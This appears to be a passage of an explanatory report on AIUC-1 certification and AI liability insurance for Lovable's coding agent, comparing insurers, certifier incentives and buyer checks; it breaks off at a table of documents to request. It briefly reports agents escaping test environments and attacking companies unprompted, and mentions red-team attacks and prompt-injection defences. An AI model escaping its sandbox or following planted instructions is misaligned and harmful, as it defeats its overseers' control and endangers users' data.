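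The general liability exclusion may matter less to Lovable's customers than it first appears. Rosanes explains that the new form applies to bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. A claim over a leaked customer database would more naturally fall under a cyber or technology policy. Those markets are changing too. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis that found professional liability insurers were moving during 2025 either to cover AI expressly or to exclude it absolutely. The insurer CFC has added AI to several of its policies, including cyber.

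Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases of agents escaping test environments and attacking companies without direct human instruction. The incidents caused no reported damage, but cyber insurers have had to review what their policies would pay for.

AIUC profits from this worry. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry think the warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. The 90% figure deserves some caution for the same reason. The exclusions are better evidence, because insurers filed them with regulators and had no obvious reason to help AIUC. But they show only that some policies have gaps. A Lovable customer with a good cyber policy may already be better protected by it than by any policy Lovable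 could buy, since the customer could claim on it directly.

### How Armilla and Testudo compare

Two other firms sell AI liability insurance backed by named Lloyd's underwriters. Both firms are coverholders, meaning Lloyd's syndicates have authorised them to accept business on the syndicates' behalf.

Armilla (2025) launched its policy in April 2025 with the Lloyd's underwriter Chaucer. Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance* describes the trigger for a payout as underperformance, meaning that an AI system fails to work as intended, makes a serious error or hallucinates, and somebody suffers damage as a result. The policy covers liabilities and legal costs. In January Armilla (2026) raised its limit to $25 million per organisation and expanded its cover for autonomous agents.

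Armilla insures both businesses that use AI and vendors that sell it, according to Lloyd's *Armilla AI*. Armilla says the claims it covers include mistakes by agents and data leaks that involve no break-in. It limits cover to $5 million per model. If Armilla treated Lovable's agent as one model, Lovable could not use the full $25 million for failures of its main product.

Testudo's product is for businesses that use generative AI. Ross describes it as protection when a company's system "causes harm". Testudo studies US lawsuits to see where the risks are, and its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, said it can quote a price within an hour. Testudo asks about the model provider, how the business uses AI, and the business in general. This is much quicker than putting an agent through thousands of tests, but the insurer learns less about how a particular agent behaves. Atrium reports that the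 limit rose to $9.25 million when Atrium and QBE joined Apollo in backing the product.

| | AIUC | Armilla | Testudo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed failures by a certified agent | An AI system underperforms and causes damage | A company's generative AI causes harm |
| Highest advertised limit | $50 million | $25 million, or $5 million per model | $9.25 million |
| Named carriers | None | Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex | Apollo, Atrium and QBE |

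AIUC advertises the highest limit but discloses the least about which insurers would pay claims. Armilla and Testudo sell this kind of insurance and name their carriers, so a buyer could reasonably expect the same information from AIUC or an insured vendor.

All three limits are small for a large corporation. Trout and colleagues write that the biggest deployments will need 10 to 100 times the current maximum of $50 million. They also describe the available policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

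### One leaked password, then forty

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a coding agent puts a customer's database password into a published app. An intruder finds it, and the customer loses $3 million. The vendor is legally responsible. Its policy covers the leak, with a limit of $5 million and a deductible (the part of the loss the policyholder pays) of $100,000.

The vendor pays the first $100,000 and the insurer pays the other $2.9 million, so the customer recovers the whole loss. If $5 million is the limit for the whole year, the vendor has $2.1 million of cover left.

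Now suppose that the agent handles passwords the same way for everyone, and intruders exploit the flaw in 40 customers' apps. Each customer loses $3 million, for a total of $120 million. What the insurer pays depends on how the limit works:

| Situation | Insurer pays | Vendor still owes |
|---|---|---|
| One customer, $5 million limit | $2.9 million | $0.1 million |
| 40 customers, one total limit of $5 million | $5 million | $115 million |
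| 40 customers, one total limit of $50 million | $50 million | $70 million |
| 40 customers, $5 million for each claim and no total limit | $116 million | $4 million |

If a single $5 million limit were split equally, each customer would get $125,000 from the insurer and would have to recover the rest from the vendor, which might go bankrupt first. Even the $50 million that AIUC advertises would cover less than half of the loss.

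The last row shows why insurers care about what counts as one event. If the policy had a limit for each event and no yearly total, the insurer could owe $5 million or $116 million, depending on whether a court treated the losses as one flaw or as 40 separate leaks. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI insurance policies specify when related losses count as one, for example when the same faulty dataset causes several errors.

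A shared flaw also makes the price harder to set. Suppose an insurer covers all 40 customers in full, and each has a 1% chance of a $3 million leak in a given year. The expected yearly loss is

40 × 0.01 × $3 million = $1.2 million

An insurer with $12 million in reserve could pay for four leaks. If the leaks are independent, the chance of five or more in a year is

P(N ≥ 5) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(40, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00005

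where *N* is the number of leaks and *C*(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* customers from 40. The insurer would run short about once in 20,000 years. But if one flaw causes every leak, there is a 1% chance each year that all 40 customers claim at once. The insurer would then be $108 million short about once a century. The average loss is the same in both cases, so past averages alone would not reveal the danger.

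A coding platform could realistically have forty customers with the same flaw. Palmer's 2025 scan of Lovable projects found 170 that exposed data, mostly because the same kind of database rule was missing. Most of those projects were probably too small to lose anywhere near $3 million.

A total limit caps what the insurer pays for one vendor's failures, but the insurer may cover many vendors that depend on the same AI model. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the market. A fault in one company's model could therefore produce claims under dozens of policies at once. So could a malicious package published under a name that several companies' models invent.

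There are some reasons to think such events will be rare. Trout and colleagues note that AI companies offer several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most developers keep a second provider ready. A backup helps if a model stops working, though it can't undo a data leak. Security researchers have also found most of the known shared flaws before anyone exploited them on a large scale. One of these flaws affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce and could have exposed customer records.

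CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, points out that AI can cause harm by giving a flawed answer while working as designed, with no attacker involved. In such cases, an insurer cannot rely on signs of a break-in to detect a spreading problem.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that the US government prepare to cover catastrophic, correlated AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to withstand catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. The $120 million loss in this example is far smaller, so insurers as a group could afford it, but they would owe the 40 customers only what the vendor's policy promised.

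## Does selling insurance make the certifier stricter or more lenient?

AIUC earns a fee when it certifies a vendor, and more if the vendor then buys insurance, so it has a reason to approve applicants. But it earns less if insured agents cause large losses, which gives it a reason to turn weak applicants away. Its founders argue that the threat of losses keeps certification strict. Critics see a conflict of interest in one company holding so many roles.

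Whether selling insurance makes AIUC stricter or more lenient depends mostly on how much of a loss it bears, and the founders have not said how much that is. In Lovable's case, it also depends on whether Lovable has bought a policy, because AIUC pays no claims for a vendor without one.

### The founders' case

The host of The Cognitive Revolution asked the founders how AIUC would avoid the mistakes of the credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings before the 2008 financial crisis to bonds that later failed. Kvist replied that Moody's, one of those agencies, had only trust at stake. AIUC has money at stake, because large losses would cut what the insurers pay it, possibly to nothing.

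Dattani also thinks insurance stops a certifier from being too strict. Insurers want their customers to grow and buy more cover, so they don't want requirements that are expensive and prevent few losses. But insurers also pay the claims, so they don't want vendors to ignore their commitments. On this view, a certifier that shares the insurers' interests will look for requirements that reduce losses.

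Kvist also told Goldman that safer agents could get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do. A vendor would then have a reason to keep making its agent safer after passing certification.

The founders also defend AIUC's decision to do several jobs that separate companies usually do. In *The Trust Gap in AI*, from the security and compliance podcast Security & GRC Decoded, Dattani said that AIUC did everything itself at first because it learned quickly from certifying real companies which requirements in its standard were unclear and which risks were missing. AIUC has since provisionally accredited another audit firm, Coalfire, and outside providers now help companies prepare. AIUC still runs the technical tests because it is hard to tell whether another firm has done them rigorously, but Dattani said it was working on letting other firms run them too.

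Some evidence suggests that the tests are demanding. Kvist said on The Cognitive Revolution that a first round sometimes finds failure rates of up to 25% for certain attacks, and that repairs often cut the rate by 90%, which would reduce a 25% rate to about 2.5%. These figures come from AIUC and don't describe any particular customer, but a certifier that wanted to please its customers would have little reason to look for so many faults.

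AIUC rarely faces a simple choice between approving and refusing applicants, because it helps them improve. The harder decision is when to stop helping. Asked about this, Kvist called it a "judgment call".

### The critics' case

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser calls AIUC's roles, from writing the standard to selling the insurance, an "incentive chain" and reports that the security researcher Zack Korman sees conflicts of interest at every step. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, attributes the same view to Korman in its guide *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) and adds that it holds however AIUC structures its insurance business.

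Neither Zeltser nor Mindgard spells out the conflict at each step, but it is easy to see how leniency could pay:

- **Writing the standard:** difficult requirements put off potential customers.
- **Testing:** AIUC helps vendors repair the weaknesses it finds, then judges the repairs.
- **Certifying:** vendors pay every year, so a refusal ends a regular source of income.
- **Selling insurance:** only certified vendors qualify, so a refusal also costs AIUC a possible sale.

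Selling insurance therefore gives AIUC both more to gain and more to lose from approving a weak agent. Mindgard reports that AIUC earns a commission on premiums, which would grow with every sale, and possibly a bonus when claims are low. The bonus would reward caution, but neither Mindgard nor the founders give its size.

The critics' argument matters more if AIUC has discretion. Kvist's remark about judgment suggests that it has a lot, and the July text of AIUC-1 sets no maximum failure rate. If AIUC relaxed a benchmark for a valuable customer, a buyer could not tell from the certificate. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast episode with Dattani and a guest from Schellman, nevertheless presents the tests as pass or fail. Trout and colleagues also write that an agent must meet benchmarks in quarterly tests to be certified, but three of them work for AIUC, a conflict they disclose.

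### Lovable's double role

Some AIUC customers have helped shape the standard they are certified against. Lovable co-wrote the white paper that extended it to coding agents, and announced its certificate two months later. Intercom, which makes the customer-service agent Fin, describes itself as both certified and a "founding technical contributor" to the standard. Dattani said on The Cognitive Revolution that the companies AIUC certifies regularly suggest changes for its quarterly revisions.

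It makes sense to involve companies that run coding agents in writing the requirements, because they see how agents fail and which safeguards work, often before researchers do. Lovable had learned from its own incidents how a missing database rule or a change to permissions can expose people's data. Someone without that experience might write a requirement that sounds sensible but breaks ordinary apps. AIUC also consults large corporations that buy agents, which would suffer from weak requirements. David Meyer, who works on certification at AIUC, told Security & GRC Decoded that AIUC meets with their security leaders every month.

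But a vendor knows its own safeguards best, and could in good faith recommend those and treat measures it lacks as optional. In the July text, for example, removing secrets from stored conversations is optional, although Lovable's April incident had exposed users' chats. Nothing suggests that Lovable asked for this, and AIUC may have had ordinary technical reasons. A public record of who proposed each requirement, and who objected, would let outsiders check whether vendors had influenced them.

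Cursor's certificate is mildly reassuring. Cursor competes with Lovable but has a very different product, so if it can also meet the requirements for coding agents, Lovable probably did not tailor them closely to itself. The requirements could still be too lenient, since both companies could benefit from an easy test.

### When refusal pays

A simple condition makes the disagreement easier to examine. Suppose a certifier has to decide whether to approve a weak applicant that wants insurance. Call the certifier's share of any losses *s*, the expected insured loss *L*, and the revenue it would give up by refusing *R*. If money is all that counts, the certifier refuses when

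s × L > R

These numbers are illustrative and not AIUC's. The applicant has an 8% chance of causing a $5 million claim, so *L* is $400,000. Refusing the applicant would cost the certifier $100,000 in fees and commission.

| Certifier's share of losses | Expected cost of approving | Revenue from approving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40,000 | $100,000 | Approve |
| 25% | $100,000 | $100,000 | Either |
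| 50% | $200,000 | $100,000 | Refuse |

The founders are right that a stake in losses can make a certifier stricter, but a small stake may change nothing. Here the certifier's share of losses has to exceed 25% (*R* / *L*) to have an effect.

AIUC's share of losses is probably not a fixed percentage. The insurers pay the claims, so AIUC can lose only income it would otherwise have received. Suppose it expects a yearly bonus of $300,000 across all its policies, and one $5 million claim would wipe that out. The weak applicant then costs AIUC 8% of $300,000, or $24,000, on average. That is 6% of the expected loss, far too little to justify a refusal. Refusing the applicant would make AIUC more money only if the expected bonus exceeded $1.25 million. AIUC could expect a bonus that large if it sold many policies, so its incentive to be strict may grow with the business.

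The condition also leaves out the price of the policy. If the insurer charges this applicant $600,000, it expects to collect $200,000 more than it pays in claims, before its other costs. AIUC would share in that profit. Both companies can profit from a risky agent if they know how risky it is, just as car insurers make money from bad drivers by charging them more. Insurance most reliably rewards an accurate estimate of the risk, which doesn't necessarily require a strict certificate. Lovable's customers see the certificate but not the premium, which is the part of the assessment that AIUC has the strongest reason to get right.

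*L* also includes only losses that a policy covers, so it is zero for a vendor with no policy, and the threat of claims gives AIUC no reason to refuse that vendor a certificate. If Lovable has no policy, the founders' main argument does not apply directly to its certificate. Even with a policy, AIUC would have no financial stake in losses above the limit or in losses that Lovable's customers had to bear themselves.

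### What reputation and the insurers change

A certifier that approves a bad agent can also lose its good name. Call the future income at risk *D*, and the chance of losing it because of this applicant *q*. The certifier now refuses when

s × L + q × D > R

With a 10% share in the example, *q* × *D* has to exceed $60,000. If the certifier would lose $5 million in future business, any chance above 1.2% is enough. The threat of losing future business could restrain AIUC more than its bonus does. AIUC is a young company, and Kvist told Goldman to expect a $500 billion market for AI agent insurance by 2030. If Kvist believes even a fraction of that forecast, AIUC has little reason to risk a scandal for one more certification fee.

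But Moody's also had a reputation to protect, and Kvist himself argues that this was not enough. Reputation restrains a certifier only if people discover the failure and connect it with the certificate. A missing database rule can go unnoticed for months. When it is discovered, the vendor could say that the fault arose after the last test, or in a part of the product that the audit did not cover.

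The insurers have the most to lose, so they have good reason to check AIUC's work. Dattani told Security & GRC Decoded that cyber insurers at Lloyd's had built a dedicated policy with AIUC for certified companies. Mindgard reports that Beazley has been named as an AIUC partner, but does not say who named it. An insurer can ask for the test results, charge a vendor more or refuse coverage. It can also stop working with AIUC, which could put AIUC out of business.

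That threat makes *D* much larger, but insurers use their power mainly to protect themselves. If an insurer declined to cover a weak vendor, AIUC could still certify it without worrying about insured losses, and buyers would still see a valid certificate.

Insurers also let their standards slip when they compete hard for customers. Trout and colleagues explain that underwriters in such a "soft market" struggle to insist on good risk management because the customer can go elsewhere. They recommend that reinsurers, which insure the insurers, and oversight bodies press for minimum requirements. AIUC's partners could face this problem, since a vendor can already buy AI cover from Armilla without an AIUC-1 certificate.

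### Underwriters Laboratories

AIUC's founders often compare their company to Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Property insurers founded UL in 1894, when electrical equipment was causing a new kind of fire. UL wrote safety standards, tested products and certified those that passed. No law required the UL mark at first, but retailers and insurers came to expect it, and electrical codes later called for certification by UL or a similar body.

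Trout and colleagues give a more recent example, the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. UL studied the technology in 1995 and published a standard for it in late 1996. The US electrical code began to require the device in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failures fell 27%, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Other improvements to homes and appliances could explain part of the drop.

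UL wrote standards, tested products against them and issued the certificates, and it still earned lasting trust. That weakens the claim that one organisation should never do all three. But UL did not sell insurance. The insurers that funded it paid for fire losses with their own capital and earned no commission when UL approved a product. UL has also remained influential since insurers stopped funding it, so a certifier evidently doesn't need a stake in insurance to stay credible.

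An older example that Kvist uses is closer to AIUC in the number of roles it combined. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin set up a fire insurance company in Philadelphia that wrote rules for safer buildings, inspected houses and paid when they burned down. The company was a mutual, meaning that its policyholders owned it, and it paid for fires out of its own funds, so *s* was close to 100%. AIUC bears a much smaller share of the losses.

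### Credit ratings before 2008

Zeltser considers credit ratings the closest precedent. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An issuer that disliked its rating could also try another agency, so a strict agency risked losing business. Like bond issuers, vendors pay for their own AIUC assessments. The comparison comes partly from AIUC itself, since TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Kvist describes the standard as modelled on SOC 2 and Moody's ratings.

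Unlike a rating agency with rivals, AIUC is currently the only source of its certificate, so a vendor that fails its tests can't get AIUC-1 from anyone else. The vendor can choose only which audit firm reviews its policies and code. Being strict therefore puts less of AIUC's business at risk than it would for a rating agency. That may change, because Mindgard expects competing standards for AI agents, perhaps from the US standards agency NIST or the international body ISO. If one of them were easier to pass, AIUC would lose more revenue by refusing applicants.

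The rating agencies had no share in the losses from bad bonds, so their record can't show how a certifier with a small share would behave. Even a large share doesn't guarantee careful judgment. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities with its own money, but it misjudged the risk and needed a government rescue in the same crisis.

### Did cyber insurance improve security?

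Cyber insurance is the most relevant test because it covers fast-changing software risks and people had similar hopes for it. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to grow the market. The idea was that insurers would use claims to learn which safeguards worked and offer discounts to companies that used them.

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff think this largely failed. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they argue that most insurers never found a good way to judge a customer's security. Insurers sent long questionnaires, from which they could learn that a company used encryption but not whether it used it properly. Most then set prices by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers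 and led them to raise prices sharply.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) a normal precaution. Trout and colleagues agree that insurers eventually helped spread it, but think this help came too late and that earlier minimum requirements could have reduced the ransomware surge.

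Cristian Trout, a research fellow at AIUC and that report's lead author, also answers Schwarcz and Wolff directly in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). Trout points out that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on several safeguards that customers must have. Trout adds that even crude pricing can help, because premiums rise as a company does more business and so discourage excessive activity. But a premium that rose with the number of projects on a coding platform would give the platform no particular reason to fix its database rules.

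These accounts are compatible. Cyber insurers did little for security for many years, then began to do more once they could inspect systems themselves and insist on specific measures. Neither article compares breaches at similar companies with and without insurance, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement the insurers caused.

AIUC's tests address the weakness that Schwarcz and Wolff describe, because a tester who tries to extract a password learns more than an underwriter who asks whether the vendor protects passwords. But Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers competing for a growing market will avoid the expense of detailed technical assessments. Testudo's promise to quote a price within an hour fits this. If AIUC can't show that its more expensive method produces better prices, its partners may switch to a cheaper one.

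Cyber insurance also created a problem that testing won't solve. Trout reports that, after an incident, insurers have sometimes provided lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because the findings could be used as evidence of negligence. This protects the insurer from a larger claim but makes the next incident harder to prevent. AIUC needs information about real incidents to update its standard and tests, but because it sells liability insurance, it has partners who may prefer to keep some of that information private.

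### Research on insurance as a way to govern AI

Insurance can also make companies more careless, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout did the research before joining AIUC and without its funding.

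The article lists two things to check. The first is whether something already causes companies to take too little care, such as fierce competition, overconfidence or a lack of money to pay for the damage they might do. If nothing does, insurance has little to correct. The second is whether insurers can and will counter moral hazard, for example by inspecting customers, charging them according to their risk and making them pay part of each loss.

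Trout finds that insurance has the most potential to improve safety for catastrophes that harm people other than a product's buyers. It has much less potential for small risks and for accidents that harm the buyers, because companies already have a commercial reason to avoid those. A leak from one Lovable app counts as a small risk, and customers who lose data can switch to another platform. The finding is awkward for AIUC because its policies mostly cover losses of this kind.

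Two features of Lovable's case do leave more room for insurance to help. First, most of Lovable's builders have no technical background, and Trout lists buyers' ignorance of a product's risks among the problems that insurers can correct. Second, the patients whose records leak from a booking site are not Lovable's customers and have no say in which platform the physiotherapist uses.

Other writers expect far more from insurance. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes a system for scoring the risks of AI systems, treats insurers as the main enforcers of safety rules. Insurers would refuse to cover uncertified systems, which would make those systems commercially unusable. The proposal depends on scores accurate enough for insurers to price the risk, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price it. It would also put more pressure on a certifier like AIUC, because vendors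 that couldn't operate without a certificate would pay more to get one and press harder for an easy pass.

CSIS, a US policy research institute, argues that insurers already regulate AI, but by withdrawing cover instead of setting standards. AIUC could improve on that by giving insurers a reason to stay in the market. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, makes this kind of argument. It presents insurance as a market incentive that could do for AI what Franklin's company did for fire safety.

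Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers. Trout agrees that the market needs help from public policy, including transparency rules and clearer liability, but would give insurers a larger role. For catastrophic risks, Trout prefers a mutual insurer owned by the major AI companies. The companies would pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to watch the others, and no single company would control the board. AIUC, by contrast, is owned by its investors, and the vendors it certifies do not pay for one another's losses.

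## Who accepts the certificate, and what else can a buyer ask for?

A company will usually put Lovable through a security review before letting its staff use it, and Lovable's certificate is useful evidence in that review. A company buying an app that somebody made with Lovable has to review the app too, but the certificate is of little help there.

### What a security review asks

As Lovable explained to its users in August, a reviewer wants to know, for example, whether a supplier encrypts data in transit, which other companies handle the data and how the supplier deals with known vulnerabilities. The supplier fills in a questionnaire and hands over documents. Established suppliers publish many of the answers on a web page called a trust centre. GitLab's *Trust Center* offers a summary of the company's latest penetration test, in which specialists try to break into its systems.

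An older version of Lovable's trust page listed a penetration test, compliance with ISO 27001 (a general standard for managing information security) and a SOC 2 Type II report from July 2025. The report covered security, availability and confidentiality, but apparently not the other two optional categories, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system does its work completely and accurately).

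AIUC-1 adds evidence about the agent. A bank's reviewer could use the SOC 2 report to see who at Lovable can access customer data, and the AIUC-1 report to see whether testers got the agent to publish a password.

The reviewer should also check who did each audit. That older trust page named Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, as its monitor. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating SOC 2 and ISO 27001 evidence and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the whistleblower's post named Lovable among hundreds of clients that Delve had "scammed". Delve denied faking evidence and said that independent audit firms issue the reports.

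The accusation is a good reason to ask for Lovable's current SOC 2 report and the name of the firm that signed it, though it doesn't show that Lovable's security was poor. IANS warns that companies relying on a flawed certificate may bear the liability. AIUC's own attacks on an agent are harder to fake, but the audit half of AIUC-1 depends on the auditor's care, as SOC 2 does.

### How AIUC-1 compares with other frameworks

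Buyers are likely to come across three other frameworks alongside AIUC-1: SOC 2, ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

| Framework | What it examines | Who oversees it | Does anyone test the agent's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and the controls around it | AIUC | Yes, at least every three months |
| SOC 2 | A service company's general controls | The AICPA | Not normally |
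| ISO 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | National accreditation bodies | Not normally |
| NIST framework | Nothing directly, since it is guidance | NIST | It recommends testing, but nobody certifies the result |

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to look for both AIUC-1 and ISO 42001. A company could do well on one and badly on the other because they assess different things. If Lovable replaced one of its models, for example, an ISO 42001 auditor would look at how the company makes such decisions and who is responsible for them, while an AIUC tester would look at what the agent does with the new model.

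Some vendors already hold several of these. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for auditors, added AIUC-1 to an ISO 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type II report. Cursor has SOC 2 and is working towards ISO 42001, according to Moras. Lovable's older trust page didn't list ISO 42001, so a buyer should ask whether the company has since obtained it.

ISO 42001 has outside supervision that AIUC-1 lacks, but it is also new. According to Sensiba, the US accreditation body ANAB approved its first ISO 42001 certifier only in September 2024.

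SOC 2 may soon overlap more with AIUC-1. The AICPA has published a draft update of the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI, but they would not necessarily require anyone to test an agent by attacking it.

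### Who has recognised AIUC-1?

On 30 June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that vendors in its public registry, STAR, could add a mark showing that they hold AIUC-1. This gives buyers a way to confirm a certificate without relying on a badge on the vendor's own website. (Ada's entry bears a date from July 2025, almost a year before the mark existed, so it presumably gives the date of Ada's certificate.)

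The registry shows the mark only for vendors that already have a STAR listing and ask for it, so an agent without the mark may still be certified. The Alliance also contributed to AIUC-1, and its announcement describes the mark as recognition of AIUC's certification process and mentions no further tests. A buyer can use the registry to confirm that a certificate exists, but not to judge how demanding the certification was.

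The AICPA's involvement could matter more, because companies already rely on the institute for SOC 2. On 19 October it announced a joint offering with AIUC. The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

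This partly answers Zeltser's objection that only AIUC's own authority made AIUC-1 a standard. But a joint product doesn't by itself give the AICPA control over AIUC-1's requirements or auditors. A buyer who receives a combined report should ask who supervised the AIUC-1 part.

More audit firms can now do the work, though AIUC still decides which ones qualify. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation in May, and Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation. The wider choice should help applicants with cost and waiting times, but it could also encourage the competition for easy audits that worries Zeltser.

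The list of certified companies has also grown and now includes KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its AI platform aIQ Capture had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. ElevenLabs' agents went through more than six times as many, so the amount of testing behind an AIUC-1 certificate evidently varies a lot. KPMG did not say how many tests its platform failed.

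The newest example is BlackLine, a maker of finance software, which announced its certificate on 18 November. According to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the company says it is the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one. Fieldguide was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work, and KPMG the first of the Big Four accounting firms. These categories are so narrow that almost any early customer can be first in one, and Lovable's claim to be the first coding agent platform is best read with that in mind.

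### Other coding agents and Lovable's retest

The joint August announcement from KPMG and AIUC names Lovable and Cursor as certified. It does not mention OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, two of the best-known coding agents. That is only weak evidence that they lack a certificate, because the announcement gives examples rather than a full list.

Cursor has disclosed more than Lovable about what its certificate covers. Moras writes that testers attacked Cursor's code editor and cloud agents in two rounds, using a set-up typical of a large company. The safeguards they tested included Auto-review, which assesses risky commands before the agent runs them. Customers can therefore compare their own settings with the tested ones. Cursor also offers its AIUC-1 report, with the scope and detailed test results, through its trust portal.

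Buyers can reasonably ask Lovable for the same kind of report. They can also ask about its first quarterly retest, which was due around 22 October. Lovable's certification notices were published before then, so they don't show whether the retest took place on time or what the results were.

### What an app's trust page adds

Lovable's trust centres give buyers some evidence about an individual app. In August Lovable announced them for every app newly published to the public, and The Next Web reported that every published app now had one. But according to Lovable's current documentation, *Trust center*, the page is off by default and the app's owner or a project administrator has to switch it on, so a missing page may mean only that nobody has done so.

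Once the page is on, Lovable visits the live app to check its encryption and the security instructions it sends to browsers. It takes other facts, such as the list of software packages in the published version, from its own records. Each result's label distinguishes a check on the app from a fact in Lovable's records or a security feature the owner has merely turned on.

Lovable ties the results to the exact version of the app that is online, repeats the checks after every publication, and does not display outdated results. The page is therefore much more current than an annual audit on the points it covers.

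The page's main weakness is that it shows only the checks an app has passed. Suppose the physiotherapist's booking site has three database tables, and one has no row-level security. The page would leave out the line about database protection, just as it would if Lovable had never run the check. Lovable admits in its documentation that a reviewer can't tell the two cases apart. But it publishes the full list of possible checks, so a buyer can compare the page with the list and ask the owner about each gap.

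The page also omits most of the app's own code and logic, where a faulty permission rule would be. To check these, a buyer needs the results of a Deep Scan (Lovable's review of the whole codebase) or a penetration test. Lovable sells AI penetration tests of individual apps, with a report intended for customers' auditors and investors.

Apps that a company publishes only to its own staff have no trust page. Administrators can instead use Workspace Insights, which Lovable introduced in July. It lists a company's projects with their security findings and publication status, and can identify projects that have no owner. Administrators can also block publication when a scan finds a critical problem, but they have to turn that setting on.

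### Whose account does the app use?

Many business apps need data from another service. Suppose an employee builds a sales dashboard and uses their own login to connect it to Salesforce, which holds the company's customer records. Everyone who opens the dashboard might then see everything that employee can see, including records Salesforce would otherwise hide from them.

App user connectors avoid this by having each person connect their own account. Lovable's *App user connectors* describes the process:

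1. The user signs in to Salesforce and approves the access the app wants.
2. Lovable encrypts the resulting token and stores it in a gateway outside the app.
3. The app sends its request to the gateway, without the token.
4. The gateway finds the user's connection, adds the token and forwards the request to Salesforce.

Salesforce then applies that user's own permissions. Lovable (2026) explained in July that the gateway also locks the destination before it attaches the token. If hidden instructions made an app send a request to an attacker's server, the request would fail and the attacker would not get the token.

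The data a connector returns is harder to protect. Lovable acknowledges that connectors reduce but don't eliminate the risk of a builder reading data that passes through their app. Salesforce's permissions also stop applying once the app copies records into its own database. The app then depends on its own access rules, which many Lovable apps have gotten wrong. For most sensitive apps, Lovable recommends storing only identifiers and non-sensitive data.

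With a setting called offline access, a Lovable-built app holds a key for each user and can act on that person's behalf at any time, even while they are away. In July Lovable presented the setting as something an administrator must turn on deliberately. According to the documentation, that is true on the Business and Enterprise plans, but the setting is always on for the Free and Pro plans, and public apps need it on any plan. An outside customer of a Lovable-built app therefore can't count on the app being able to act only while they are signed in.

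The certificate alone doesn't show whether AIUC tested any of this. Lovable published its explanation of the connectors a week after the certificate. A buyer would have to check whether the audit's scope included the gateway.

### Has the certificate changed what companies buy?

The Next Web argued that the certificate, trust centres and connectors make Lovable's apps easier to buy, but gave no example of a company that bought something because of them. Gustafsson told users that the certificate would make it easier to use Lovable for sensitive work. That is plausible, but it was a seller's prediction, made before buyers had time to react.

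Suppliers had made similar claims about Lovable's earlier certificates. Delve, which sold Lovable its compliance work for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and European data protection, says in a customer story that this work took less than 20 days and opened up sales to large companies. The most specific claim about AIUC's testing comes from Kvist, who sells it and says it helped Ada win a large social media company as a customer.

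Usage figures don't show whether buyers accept the certificate either. In the article announcing Cursor's certificate, Moras also reported that 70% of the Fortune 500 use Cursor, so the certificate can't explain that adoption. Lovable was also growing very fast before July.

There is better evidence that buyers are interested. According to KPMG's announcement, more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies help shape the standard through AIUC's consortium. This takes time, so they presumably expect some benefit. But their participation doesn't show that their employers require AIUC-1 or approve certified products faster. It would be stronger evidence if a buyer asked for the certificate by name in a tender, or had records showing that its reviews of certified agents took less time.

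### Documents to request

A company that is considering Lovable for its staff could ask for the following, probably under a confidentiality agreement:

| Document | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
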